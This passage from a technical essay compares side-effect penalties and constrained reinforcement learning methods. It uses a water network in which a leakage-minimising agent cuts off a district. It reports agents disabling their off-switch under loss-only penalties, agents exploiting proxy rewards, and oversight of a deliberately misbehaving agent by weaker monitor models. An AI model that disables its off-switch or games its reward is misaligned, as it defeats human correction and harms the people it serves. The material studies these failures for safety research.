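*Relative reachability* instead averages the loss over all possible states:

d = average over all states x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(actual state; x), 0)

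Relative reachability penalises burst mains more than a mended pipe because they put far more states out of reach. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure in Sokoban, the box-pushing gridworld. Agents with no penalty or with the unreachability penalty took the shortest route and trapped the box. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took a slightly longer, safe route under all three baselines.

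The example network has three valves with three positions each, which gives 27 states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. With γᵣ = 1, closing district C puts no state out of reach, so the penalty is zero however large λ is, and the agent closes all three valves.

With γᵣ = 0.99 there is a small penalty, because going back takes time. Suppose the agent can move one valve an hour, to any position. Closing C when it is throttled puts the nine states in which C is throttled one step further away, a deviation of about 0.0033. Throttling C when it is open also puts nine states one step further away, so the deviation is the same. Each move saves 15 m³/h in district C, so no value of λ would make the agent throttle the valve and stop there.

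Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about. This doesn't help here, because throttling and closing both make some of the states in which C has water harder to reach, so extra weight on those states raises both penalties equally.

They also acknowledge that the measure accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not the reward the agent would lose on the way. This matters a great deal in the valve case, because the agent could reopen C within the hour but never will, since it would then lose 15 points every hour.

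### Attainable utility

In 2019, Turner and colleagues proposed *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, which replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent a set of *auxiliary goals*, each with its own reward function. The agent doesn't pursue these goals, but it estimates how well it could. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the return it could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and from then on did its best for goal i. Then:

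penalty = sum over all goals of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

penalised reward = proxy reward − λ × penalty ÷ scale

The scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, do nothing) over all goals. Dividing by it keeps the penalty the same if the designer doubles all the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one goal for each state and no penalty for gains.

The auxiliary goals can be random because, Turner and colleagues argue, the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others. For example, paint spilled on a factory floor hinders every goal that needs a clean floor. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals can therefore probably still pursue the right one, even if its designers haven't yet worked out what that is.

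For the valve case, I'll assume one goal for each district, worth 1 for every hour in which the district has water. These goals suit the problem unusually well. To keep the numbers small, γ is 0.9 per hour instead of 0.99, so an unbroken supply is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

If the agent closes C, the district's goal earns nothing this hour. But the calculation assumes that the agent would then do its best for that goal, which means reopening the valve an hour later. The closure is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9:

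| Action in district C | Value of the action to C's goal | Value of doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close the throttled valve | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Leave it closed | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Reopen it | 10 | 9 | 1 |

Closing C from the throttled state saves 15 m³/h forever, which is worth 150 at this discount. λ must therefore exceed 150 to prevent the closure if the penalty is unscaled. Scaling raises that threshold to 4,500 because it divides the penalty by 30, the combined baseline value of the three goals. At γ = 0.99, the gain would rise to 1,500, but the unscaled penalty would still be 1.

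Any λ large enough to prevent permanent closure would also prevent repairs. Suppose the agent closes C, has the pipes repaired and returns the district to throttled pressure after four hours. The lower leakage is worth about 130, but the penalty is λ for closing the valve and, after discounting, about 0.66λ for reopening it. Permanent closure is worth 150 and has a penalty of only λ, so the agent prefers it to the repair at every λ.

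Other auxiliary goals wouldn't change this much. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, proved a limit on how far the values of two states can differ. If the agent can get from either state to the other within k steps, then for any goal worth between 0 and 1 per step, the difference is at most

(1 − γᵏ) ÷ (1 − γ)

The penalty is 1 for a valve that the agent can reopen in one hour, and the limit for a permanent loss is 10 at γ = 0.9. Simulating several hours of inaction before comparing the values doesn't get around the limit either, because after nine hours the valve is still only one hour from being open. The inaction baseline helps because the penalty of 1 would then recur every hour, and λ would only have to exceed 15.

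### Why gains count as well as losses

AUP penalises the agent for reopening C because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change. Relative reachability ignores gains, which seems more sensible when a district gets its water back.

Turner and colleagues counted gains in attainable utility as well as losses, because a measure that ignored gains wouldn't penalise an agent for disabling its off-switch. The agent can't achieve any of its auxiliary goals once it is switched off, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility compared with doing nothing.

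Krakovna and colleagues found this in their experiments with the inaction baseline, where agents disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses and left it alone when the measure also counted gains. The researchers add that counting gains can discourage desirable changes. Reopening a district after a repair would be one such change.

### Results in gridworlds and SafeLife

In 2019, Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability in five gridworlds. The AUP agents had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, although five were enough in the crate test.

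| What the agent had to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

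The table makes relative reachability look worse than it is. It used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, while AUP used the stepwise baseline and counted gains too. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with AUP's settings. Experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support this, since the two measures performed about equally well when they shared a baseline.

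AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a network of 300 three-position valves has about 10¹⁴³ states. AUP needs one value function for each auxiliary goal, no matter how many states there are.

Tests in five small gridworlds give little evidence of how a penalty would work in a large environment. Wainwright and Eckersley thought both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments, and they presented a harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. Green cells don't affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how far the agent has disturbed them.

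A year later, Turner and colleagues adapted AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a small neural network to compress each view of the grid into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. The table compares AUP with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, easy version | 28% | Higher |
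| Building patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This is a surprisingly good result for a goal that contained no information about which cells mattered. But Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels, and the results varied between sets of levels. More auxiliary goals had helped in the gridworlds, but here using four or eight made the side effects worse, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why. When they raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

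Turner and colleagues also tried a cruder penalty on every cell that differed from its starting state. It often caused fewer side effects than AUP, but the agents earned less reward, and usually none when new cells appeared at random. They attribute part of AUP's advantage to its leniency towards reversible changes. An AUP agent could push a crate out of its way for a small penalty because it could put the crate back later. The same leniency means that closing district C would incur only a small penalty.

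*HarvestBench* (2026), a newer test for agents built on language models, differs from SafeLife in measuring how much an agent will give up to avoid harm. The task never mentions the animals in its environment, and agents must use fuel to avoid killing them. The valve agent faces a similar trade-off, because it loses 15 points an hour by keeping district C supplied at throttled pressure.

### Harm that the agent could undo but won't

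Reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could still do, so they can miss harm that it could reverse but doesn't. The agent could restore district C's water within the hour, so by either measure it has lost almost nothing. But the leakage reward gives it no reason to reopen the valve, and 1,000 people stay without water.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the closely related criticism that AUP, like the future-task method Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, protects the agent's own options. It proposes first constraining harm to the people affected, then letting the agent pursue its objective only within that constraint.

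Turner and colleagues mainly aimed to keep mistakes correctable. They describe reward design as a process in which designers see what goes wrong and improve the reward. In the meantime, the agent should do nothing that would make the improvement useless, such as wrecking a factory's equipment. Suppose the water company hears about the dry taps after a day and rewrites the reward. All the valves and pipes still work, so the new agent can restore the supply at once. By this standard, closing a valve is a minor mistake. But district C has still had 24,000 person-hours without water, and correcting the reward doesn't undo that harm.

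*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a way to keep AUP's formula without assuming that the agent would reopen the valve. It replaces the values Qᵢ with scores from *overseers*, which can be anything that produces a number, such as other models or simple rules. An overseer for the water network could score each action by how many people would have water in the next hour. The method also lets the designer choose a cautious baseline action in each state, such as the one that minimises a known harm. If that action is to reopen C, the score for leaving the valve closed differs from the baseline's by 1,000 people every hour.

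The paper tested this approach, with automatic adjustment of λ, on coding tasks and on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that score harmful choices. In the coding tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that the researchers had set up to misbehave. In the games, the agents committed substantially fewer ethical violations and kept most of their reward. For the valves, though, someone would still have to think of an overseer that counts how many people have water. The formula also keeps the absolute value, so it penalises the agent even for actions that the overseers rate as better than the baseline.

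### A fuller description of the town

A defender of reachability could reply that 27 valve positions describe a town very poorly. A fuller description would include the contamination in the pipes and the health of the residents, and closing a valve can permanently worsen both. For example, if a patient in district C's hospital dies for lack of water, reopening the valve won't reverse the death.

This reply is right about deaths. Suppose the state also records whether one particular patient is alive, which doubles the number of states to 54. While the patient lives, the agent can reach all 54. After the death, it can reach only 27, so relative reachability is 0.5 even without discounting. Under AUP, the attainable value of a goal that gives 1 for every hour the patient is alive falls from 10 to 0. A long closure is also more likely to kill someone than a four-hour repair, so recording more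 in the state could help to penalise the closure more than the repair.

The penalty is still badly scaled, because each death adds less to it than the one before. If the state records whether each of several patients is alive, the first death puts half of all states out of reach, and the second puts half of the remaining ones out of reach. The first death therefore adds 0.5 to the deviation and the tenth adds about 0.001, so the penalty would give an agent that had already caused nine deaths almost no reason to prevent another.

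A lot of the harm also leaves no permanent trace. A family that spends a week carrying buckets and skipping showers may be just as healthy afterwards as before. The designer could make every hour of closure count as irreversible by adding a running total of person-hours without water, which can never go down. But a designer who thought of that total could subtract it from the reward directly.

### Penalties on other people's welfare

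In *Be Considerate* (2021; conference version 2022), Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues criticised earlier methods for considering only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent has to protect other people's prospects instead, so it estimates how well those people will do when they act for themselves. The residents of district C can turn their taps but can't reopen the valve, so a lasting closure lowers the value of their goal from 10 to 0. With AUP, the same closure lowered that value only to 9.

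In the basic version, the agent finishes its task and other people then use whatever it has left behind. It doesn't know exactly what they want, so it works with a set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. In its last step it receives

α₁ × its own reward + γ × α₂ × sum over all V of P(V) × V(final state)

Before that, it receives only α₁ times its own reward. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ *caring coefficients*. The agent ignores everyone else if α₂ = 0 and ignores its own task if α₁ = 0.

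The valve agent never finishes, so it would never reach the step in which other people's welfare counts. Alamdari and colleagues recognise the related danger that an agent might avoid finishing to put off a penalty. They prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, the agent loses reward at every step and it can always finish. The leakage task doesn't meet these conditions.

They also have a version for agents that act at the same time as other people. In every step, the agent receives

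α₁ × its own reward + sum over all other people i of αᵢ × the expected reward of i

Suppose district C counts as one "person" whose reward is 1 for each hour with water, and α₁ is 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent gains 150 points and loses 10α₂ by closing the district permanently, so any α₂ above 15 prevents this. With a four-hour repair, it gains about 130 and loses about 3.4α₂, which is worthwhile if α₂ is below about 38. When α₂ is between 15 and about 38, the agent therefore closes the district, has it repaired and then restores the water. AUP with the stepwise baseline had no such range.

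### What considerate agents did

Alamdari and colleagues tested their method in a gridworld modelled on Minecraft. Two agents must each build a box in a locked factory that has only one key. The first agent can leave with the key, which makes the second agent's task impossible. This is much like closing a valve, because the agent that acts loses none of its own abilities.

The table shows the results when both agents acted at the same time, with α₁ = 1. Rewards are negative because every step subtracts a point.

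| α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total | What the first agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 | Left with the key |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 | Used the key, then returned it |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 | Let the other agent go first |

The first agent lost one point by returning the key and saved the second agent 90, so even a very small α₂ was enough to make it return the key. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent gave up eight points to save the second agent eight, which left the total unchanged.

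In another example, a neighbour loses 20 points if anyone walks through her garden. An agent that ignores her loss takes the shortest path, through the garden. If it multiplies her loss by a coefficient of 1, it walks around the garden. If the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third person to take the long way round. A valve agent with too much concern for one district might refuse to repair leaks there, and everyone who pays for the lost water would be worse off.

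The designer must also decide how to combine different people's interests. Alamdari and colleagues compare three rules in an example where the agent plays with a doll and leaves it somewhere for the others:

- If the agent maximises the average value, it leaves the doll near most of the others.
- If it maximises the lowest value, it leaves the doll where the person furthest away has the shortest walk.
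- If only losses compared with the start count, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one of them.

A simple average over the town's residents gives little weight to district C. The Rawlsian approach, which uses the lowest value, would protect the district but ignore how many people were cut off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes a compromise that gives larger coefficients to people with lower expected returns. This would favour anyone without water and still account for how many there were.

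Counting only losses also leaves a loophole, because an agent might cause some harm and do just enough good to balance it, as Alamdari and colleagues warn. If a single value function represented the whole town, extra hours of supply in district A could offset a closure in district C.

### Knowing what other people want

All of this depends on having the right value functions. *Be Considerate* doesn't try to solve the problem of finding them, though it suggests designers could watch the environment, run simulations or ask large numbers of people. If the estimates are wrong, designers may believe a policy protects people when it doesn't. People may also report their gains and losses on very different scales, and coefficients that make these reports comparable are hard to find.

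One shortcut, used in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), is to assume that other people want what the agent wants. The agent imagines trading places with someone else and estimates the reward it would receive there. This makes sense if both of them lose reward when they get hurt. But the valve agent is rewarded only for low leakage, so if it imagined being a resident of a district with dry taps and no leaks, it would conclude that the resident was well off.

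Alamdari and colleagues describe a less demanding alternative. The designer lists tasks that other people may want to do, such as cooking, showering or running a dialysis machine, and how likely each one is, but doesn't have to estimate how much each is worth. The agent then earns reward for leaving the world in a state where people can start those tasks. A closed valve makes most of these tasks impossible, so even with a short list the agent would lose much of this reward by closing it, provided the list includes tasks that need water.

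By this point the designer has supplied most of what was missing from the original reward. If each resident's reward is −1 for every hour without water and all the caring coefficients are 1, the agent's reward is −L − N, which is the example's true value. The method gives the designer a systematic reason to ask who else the agent affects, and it can handle uncertainty about the answer. But it is no longer a general penalty that would work for a designer who hadn't thought about customers.

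A successor from January 2025, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, returns to a more general penalty and combines it with concern for others. Its side-effect term averages the losses across several imagined value functions and ignores the gains, so an agent could reopen district C without a penalty. However, with the stepwise baseline, the agent would also receive no penalty for leaving the district closed.

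### People's control over their own taps

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measures how much control other people have, without asking what they want. Its measure is *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose a resident has an even chance of turning on a tap each hour. If the district has water, the resident's choice determines whether water flows, so it carries one bit of information an hour. If the valve is closed, no water flows either way, and the choice carries zero bits.

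Yang and colleagues add up a bystander's empowerment over time under the policy the agent actually follows and under a reference policy. Any shortfall from the reference total counts as *disempowerment*. If the reference policy keeps the water on, each such resident loses 10 bits from permanent closure at γ = 0.9 and about 3.4 bits from a four-hour repair. The measure therefore distinguishes a valve the agent could reopen from one it does reopen. Yang and colleagues argue that relative reachability and AUP can miss losses of this kind, because a state may remain reachable even though the bystander's own actions no longer lead to it.

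Yang and colleagues tested agents on 400 randomly generated grids, each with a user whom the agent was helping and a bystander whom it wasn't. Compared with an agent acting at random, the helping agent disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on its abilities and objective. Both extremes came from agents that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The 96% rate came from an agent that tried to infer the user's goal, and the 27% rate from one that tried to increase the user's empowerment. The researchers suspect that the first agent treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it.

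In one grid, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The agent could have moved the box but left it there, because freeing the bystander did nothing for the user. Similarly, the agent would leave District C without water after a repair if it gained nothing by turning the water back on.

Control isn't the same as welfare, however. Under the definition Yang and colleagues use, a dialysis unit that always keeps its water running has no empowerment from its taps, because its actions never vary. Cutting off its water wouldn't change that figure. Krakovna and colleagues had objected in 2018 that empowerment can also stay the same when one option replaces another. A resident who lost a tap and gained a switch for a street lamp might have as much empowerment as before.

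Yang and colleagues also tried to remedy this by rewarding the agent for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this on 110 grids. In 106 of them, an agent that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward. The agent had to know which actions the bystander could take. Yang and colleagues doubt that this is realistic when there are many bystanders, and the example network has 16,000.

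## Setting the penalty weight, and using limits instead

Suppose the designer has decided exactly what to count, and the agent loses λ points for each person without water in each hour:

penalised reward = −L − λN

With λ = 1, this equals the true value in the example. A designer who doesn't know how many cubic metres of water should count the same as one hour without supply has to choose λ some other way, and a poor choice can leave the hospital without water or stop the repairs.

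### How large the weight has to be

In the throttled network, closing a district saves its leakage every hour and costs λ for each of its residents. Closing it therefore raises the agent's reward whenever

λ < leakage saved per hour ÷ number of residents

The threshold is 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001 for district A, 20 ÷ 5,000 = 0.004 for B, and 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.015 for C. At a penalty weight of 0.005, A and B keep their water, but C, which contains the hospital, loses it because the agent gains 15 points an hour by closing C and loses only 5.

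At that weight, the agent reopens C's valve once the crew has repaired the pipes, because the district then leaks 3 m³/h when throttled, and the penalty for keeping it closed exceeds the reward for stopping that leak. At weights below 0.003, C stays closed even after the repair.

Too large a weight prevents the repairs themselves. Repairing A cuts off 10,000 people for four hours, which costs 40,000λ. The agent saves 10 m³/h while the district is closed and 8 m³/h for the other 8,756 hours of the year:

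saving = 4 × 10 + 8,756 × 8 = 70,088 m³

Over a year, the repair pays only if λ is below 70,088 ÷ 40,000, or about 1.75. The same calculation for the other districts gives these thresholds:

| District | Closing pays below | Closing still pays after a repair below | Repairing stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1.75 |
| B | 0.004 | 0.0008 | 7.0 |
| C | 0.015 | 0.003 | 26.3 |

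Any weight between 0.015 and 1.75 deters all three closures and allows all three repairs. The top of this range is more than 100 times the bottom, so even a rough guess might fall inside it.

The range is much narrower for an agent that discounts the future heavily. At γ = 0.99 an hour, the water saved by repairing A is worth about 808 points, and the penalty for the closure is about 39,400λ. The repair is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.0205, which leaves a range of 0.015 to 0.0205.

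In a less uniform network, there may be no suitable weight. Suppose a fourth valve serves a farm with four residents, at the end of a long main that leaks 10 m³/h when throttled. Until someone repairs the main, closing the valve increases the agent's reward at any λ below 2.5, but a λ above 2.5 would stop repairs in A. The designer would have to give the farm's residents a larger weight than everyone else, or protect them in some other way.

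### Finding a weight by trial

Designers usually try several weights and keep the one that seems to work. The dam task in *Gym4ReaL* leaves the user to set the weights on two of its penalties. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 79 studies of heating and cooling control, which found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

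Liebeskind and colleagues tried twelve penalty weights, w, from 0.02 to 2, for a controller that runs a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. The controller loses points for the energy it uses, and w points for each degree by which the temperature is outside a comfortable range. At the lowest values of w, the best policy was not to heat at all, and the temperature averaged about 7 degrees outside the range over the two-week tests. This is the same kind of solution as closing the valves, because the controller saves energy by ending the service.

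Most of the change in behaviour came at weights between about 0.05 and 0.4. As the weight rose from 0.375 to 2, the two learning agents used only 5% and 9% more energy, while discomfort fell by a factor of about seven. The right weight also depended on the algorithm. At a weight of 0.07, the learning agents already heated the house, but a controller that used a model of the building to plan a day ahead still left it cold.

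Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran a larger search in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, testing 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10 on eight standard tasks. The best weight varied greatly between tasks, so a value that suits one water network may be wrong for another.

If the designer sets the weight by trial and error, starting high is safer. At λ = 100, the agent in the example throttles the valves and repairs nothing. As the designer lowers λ, the agent starts to repair C at about 26, B at 7 and A at 1.75, and the designer can stop there. If the designer starts at zero instead, the agent first cuts off the whole town, and C is the last district to get its water back as λ rises. The order matters less in a simulator, because no real people lose water, but a simulator with the wrong number of people behind a valve would give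 the wrong weight.

### Limits and the multiplier

Instead of pricing the harm, the designer can state how much of it is acceptable. The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe as an ordinary decision problem with added costs and limits. With one cost, the agent must find the policy π that

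maximises J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost, usually discounted, and d is the limit. In the valve case, the reward could be −L and the cost N, so nobody has to decide how many cubic metres one person's supply is worth.

A weight usually comes back during training, however. The most common way to solve such a problem is to give the cost a weight λ, called a *Lagrange multiplier*, and let training adjust it:

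1. Train the policy for a while on reward − λ × cost.
2. Measure the policy's cost and compare it with d.
3. Change λ to λ + η(J_C − d), or to zero if the result is negative. The step size η sets how fast λ moves.
4. Repeat.

The multiplier rises while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method is guaranteed to converge to the best policy that stays within the limit, given unlimited data.

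A calculation for the example network shows how the price develops. Repairing all three districts once a year takes 64,000 person-hours of lost supply, which is an average of 7.3 people without water at any time. Let d be 7.3 and η be 0.0000002, and leave out repairs for the moment:

| Updates so far | λ | Districts closed | People without water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, B and C | 16,000 |
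| 1 | 0.0032 | B and C | 6,000 |
| 2 | 0.0044 | C | 1,000 |
| 56 | 0.0151 | None | 0 |

District C stays closed 54 updates longer than District B. Reopening it takes the highest penalty weight of any district, and its closure raises that weight slowly because so few people live there.

The process continues after update 56. With everyone supplied, the cost is below the limit, so λ falls gradually until the agent gains more from closing C than it loses to the penalty. The agent closes the valve again, λ rises sharply, and the cycle repeats. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that methods of this kind can oscillate.

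In this example, repairs save far more water per person-hour of lost supply than plain closures do, so the agent would use its whole allowance of lost supply on repairs. The multiplier λ could then settle anywhere between 0.015 and 1.75, the range found by hand above. With a tighter limit, λ would rise above 1.75 and the agent would leave the pipes in A unrepaired.

### Broken limits during and after training

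The multiplier responds only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so agents can spend much of their training in violation. A standard method, PPO-Lagrangian, combines the multiplier with the learning algorithm PPO. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on two simulated tasks. The agents were over the limit for 68% of training on CarPush and 81% on RacecarGoal.

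The paper's own method starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually. It also estimates the disturbances that push the cost up and down, so that λ can respond sooner. This reduced the violations to 42% and 47%, or to 29% and 34% with a different learning algorithm, TRPO. With two other algorithms, the new method barely helped in RacecarGoal. Even the best of these results would be unacceptable for an agent that learned by moving real valves.

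Training in a simulator avoids that problem, provided the finished agent respects the limit. Spoor and colleagues compared the simple rule for updating λ in step 3 with another, called PID, on four navigation tasks. PID also accounts for the current size of the excess and how fast the cost is growing. When the limit was 10, the simple rule ended within it on all four tasks, while PID exceeded it on three, once with an average cost of 27.5. When the limit was 25, PID exceeded it on one task and the simple rule on three, though never by more than two points. A designer would have needed to know the limit and test both rules to choose the better one.

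Some agents far exceed their limits even after training. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), an agent trained with a multiplier had a violation limit of 1%, but the final versions had violation rates of 43% on a pendulum and 59% on a quadrotor drone. The pendulum result varied enormously between runs. The paper's own method overrides unsafe actions, which prevents such violations by design.

Achiam and colleagues try to prevent violations by predicting the cost of each new policy before adopting it. Their algorithm, CPO, picks the update with the best predicted reward among those whose predicted cost stays within d, and lets the policy change only a little at a time. They prove that the new policy's cost is at most

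d + √(2δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the size of the change and ε is the largest difference that the new choice of actions makes to the expected cost in any state. Achiam and colleagues report that CPO successfully enforced its limits in simulated robot tasks.

The guarantee alone wouldn't reassure a water company. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the possible excess is about 1,400 times ε. If ε is 1,000 person-hours, the excess could reach 1.4 million person-hours, while cutting off the whole town forever would total 1.6 million, discounted at the same rate.

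A stronger guarantee is possible if the agent has a safe policy to fall back on. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) use such a fallback in three steps:

1. Add up the cost so far.
2. Add a pessimistic estimate of what the next action would cost if the fallback policy took over afterwards.
3. If the total reaches the budget, hand control to the fallback now.

They prove that this keeps the agent within its limit throughout learning with high probability, if the fallback is safe and the uncertainty estimates from the agent's model of the world are correct. In simulators and on real hardware, the method was safer than the alternatives they tested.

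For the valves, the fallback could be a policy that reopens any closed district. Suppose each district may lose its water for four hours, and the estimate allows an hour for reopening. The fallback would then take over after three hours, before a four-hour repair was finished, so the budget would need to allow more time than the repair itself takes.

Keeping the objective separate from the safety limit prevents reward hacking, as Wendl and colleagues argue, but only the kind the limit was written for. If the limit counts hours without water, the agent can't gain by cutting people off for longer, but it can still send them dirty water.

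### When the limit is zero

A limit of zero, which would forbid dry taps altogether, may be impossible to meet. Liebeskind and colleagues set a limit of zero on discomfort in their simulated house, but some test periods began with the house already outside the comfortable range, so no controller could meet it. Because discomfort was above zero after every trial, the multiplier could only rise, and it reached its maximum of 100 in all ten training runs.

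The resulting agents used 30% and 33% more energy than agents trained with a fixed weight of 2. Their discomfort was 11% and 43% lower, but not zero. In effect, the supposedly hard limit was a very large weight, set by the maximum that the researchers had chosen for λ.

Burst mains would have the same effect in the water network. If a burst sometimes cuts off a street whatever the agent does, a limit of zero pushes λ to its maximum. Any λ above about 26 stops every repair, which would probably lead to more bursts.

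Liebeskind and colleagues point out that a limit above zero would let the multiplier settle, but they call this "a different specification". With such a limit, the designer has to decide how much lost supply to allow and how to share it out.

### Who bears the allowed harm

The next table compares four ways to write a limit on service. It assumes that the valves can hold any pressure:

| Limit | What the agent may do | Repairs possible |
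|---|---|---|
| At least 20 metres of pressure in every district at all times | Lower every district to 20 metres | None |
| At least 90% of people have water at all times | Close C for good | Only in C |
| At most four hours a year without water per person, averaged over the town | Close C for 64 hours a year | All |
| At most four hours a year without water in each district | Close every district for four hours a year | All |

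The pressure floor protects everyone and brings leakage down to 8 + 16 + 12 = 36 m³/h, but it rules out repairs. Repairing all three districts would cut leakage at the same pressure to 7.2 m³/h, so the floor wastes 28.8 m³/h, or about 252,000 m³ a year.

The 90% rule is worse, although it sounds like a reasonable service target. It allows the agent to close C permanently, because 15,000 of the 16,000 people, almost 94%, would still have water. At 20 metres, A and B together leak 24 m³/h, so the agent gains 12 points an hour from the closure. Yet the rule forbids a four-hour repair in A, because only 37.5% of the town would have water during the repair.

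A designer could try to fix either rule by adding an exception for repairs. But if the exception has no time limit, the agent can keep C closed all year by leaving the crew there.

The averaged allowance is 16,000 × 4 = 64,000 person-hours. If repairs are due in all three districts, the agent uses the whole allowance for them. In a year when no crew is available, it chooses the closures that save the most water per person-hour. With the valves throttled, 1,000 person-hours without supply save 1 m³ in A, 4 m³ in B and 15 m³ in C. The agent therefore uses the whole allowance in C, where residents go without water for 64 hours, which averages to four hours per person across the town.

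Separate limits for each district prevent this, but in a year without repairs the agent would still close every district for its full four hours to save a little water. A direct penalty with λ between 0.015 and 1.75 would remove that incentive. The two methods work well together because the penalty discourages pointless closures and the limit protects each district if the weight is too low.

A limit on *expected* harm also averages over chance outcomes. If a policy has a 1% chance each year of cutting off the whole town's water for 400 hours, each person's expected time without water is four hours a year, so the policy satisfies even the separate limits if they apply to expected hours.

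Some episodes can have a much higher safety cost than the average. *Saute RL* (2022) reports safety costs for several methods on a driving task called Car Goal. With CPO, the average was 16.75, but one episode in ten had a safety cost of at least 53, and one in a hundred had at least 73. The paper's method gives the agent its remaining safety budget as an input. At least 99% of its episodes had no safety cost, and its task score was 2.81, slightly lower than CPO's 2.91.

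### Adjusting the weight after deployment

The multiplier normally stops changing when training ends. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati instead adjust the weight while the agent is in use, without retraining it. Their penalty is the version of attainable utility preservation that uses overseers' scores:

Δ(s, a) = sum over all overseers of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

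Here qᵢ(s, a) is one overseer's score for action a in state s, and a₀ is the cautious baseline action. The agent takes the action with the highest U − λΔ, where U is its own score for the action. Someone then measures the harm ℓ on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ changes:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The designer chooses α, the average harm they will tolerate. With a step size η of 0.1 and a target α of 0.05, a fully harmful step raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. A harmless step lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to offset one fully harmful step.

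Overman and Bayati prove a limit on the average harm over the first n steps. They assume that the baseline action is harmless and that the agent always chooses it once λ reaches some value λ̄. If λ starts at λ₀, then

average harm ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) ÷ n

The second term shrinks as n grows, so the long-run average is at most α. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose. If reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D ÷ n. For a water company that hears about dry taps up to 24 hours later, the bound is 24 percentage points higher after 100 hours and 2.4 points higher after 1,000.

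The method came close to its targets in the MACHIAVELLI text adventure games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Hero of Kendrickstone* for 100 steps in each of ten runs. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers, each judging one value such as honesty or fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the harm score counted only violations beyond that minimum, so the agent didn't lose points for violations it couldn't avoid.

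| Target α | Violation rate | Highest λ reached | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | – | 35.0 |
| 0.05 | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| 0.15 | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | – | 54.0 |

The violation rate slightly exceeded the strictest target, which Overman and Bayati attribute to the small number of steps. At a target of 0.15, the agent earned about as much as it did without a penalty and committed roughly 40% fewer violations. These results depend on how well Sonnet 4.5 can recognise ethical violations, because separate calls to it counted them.

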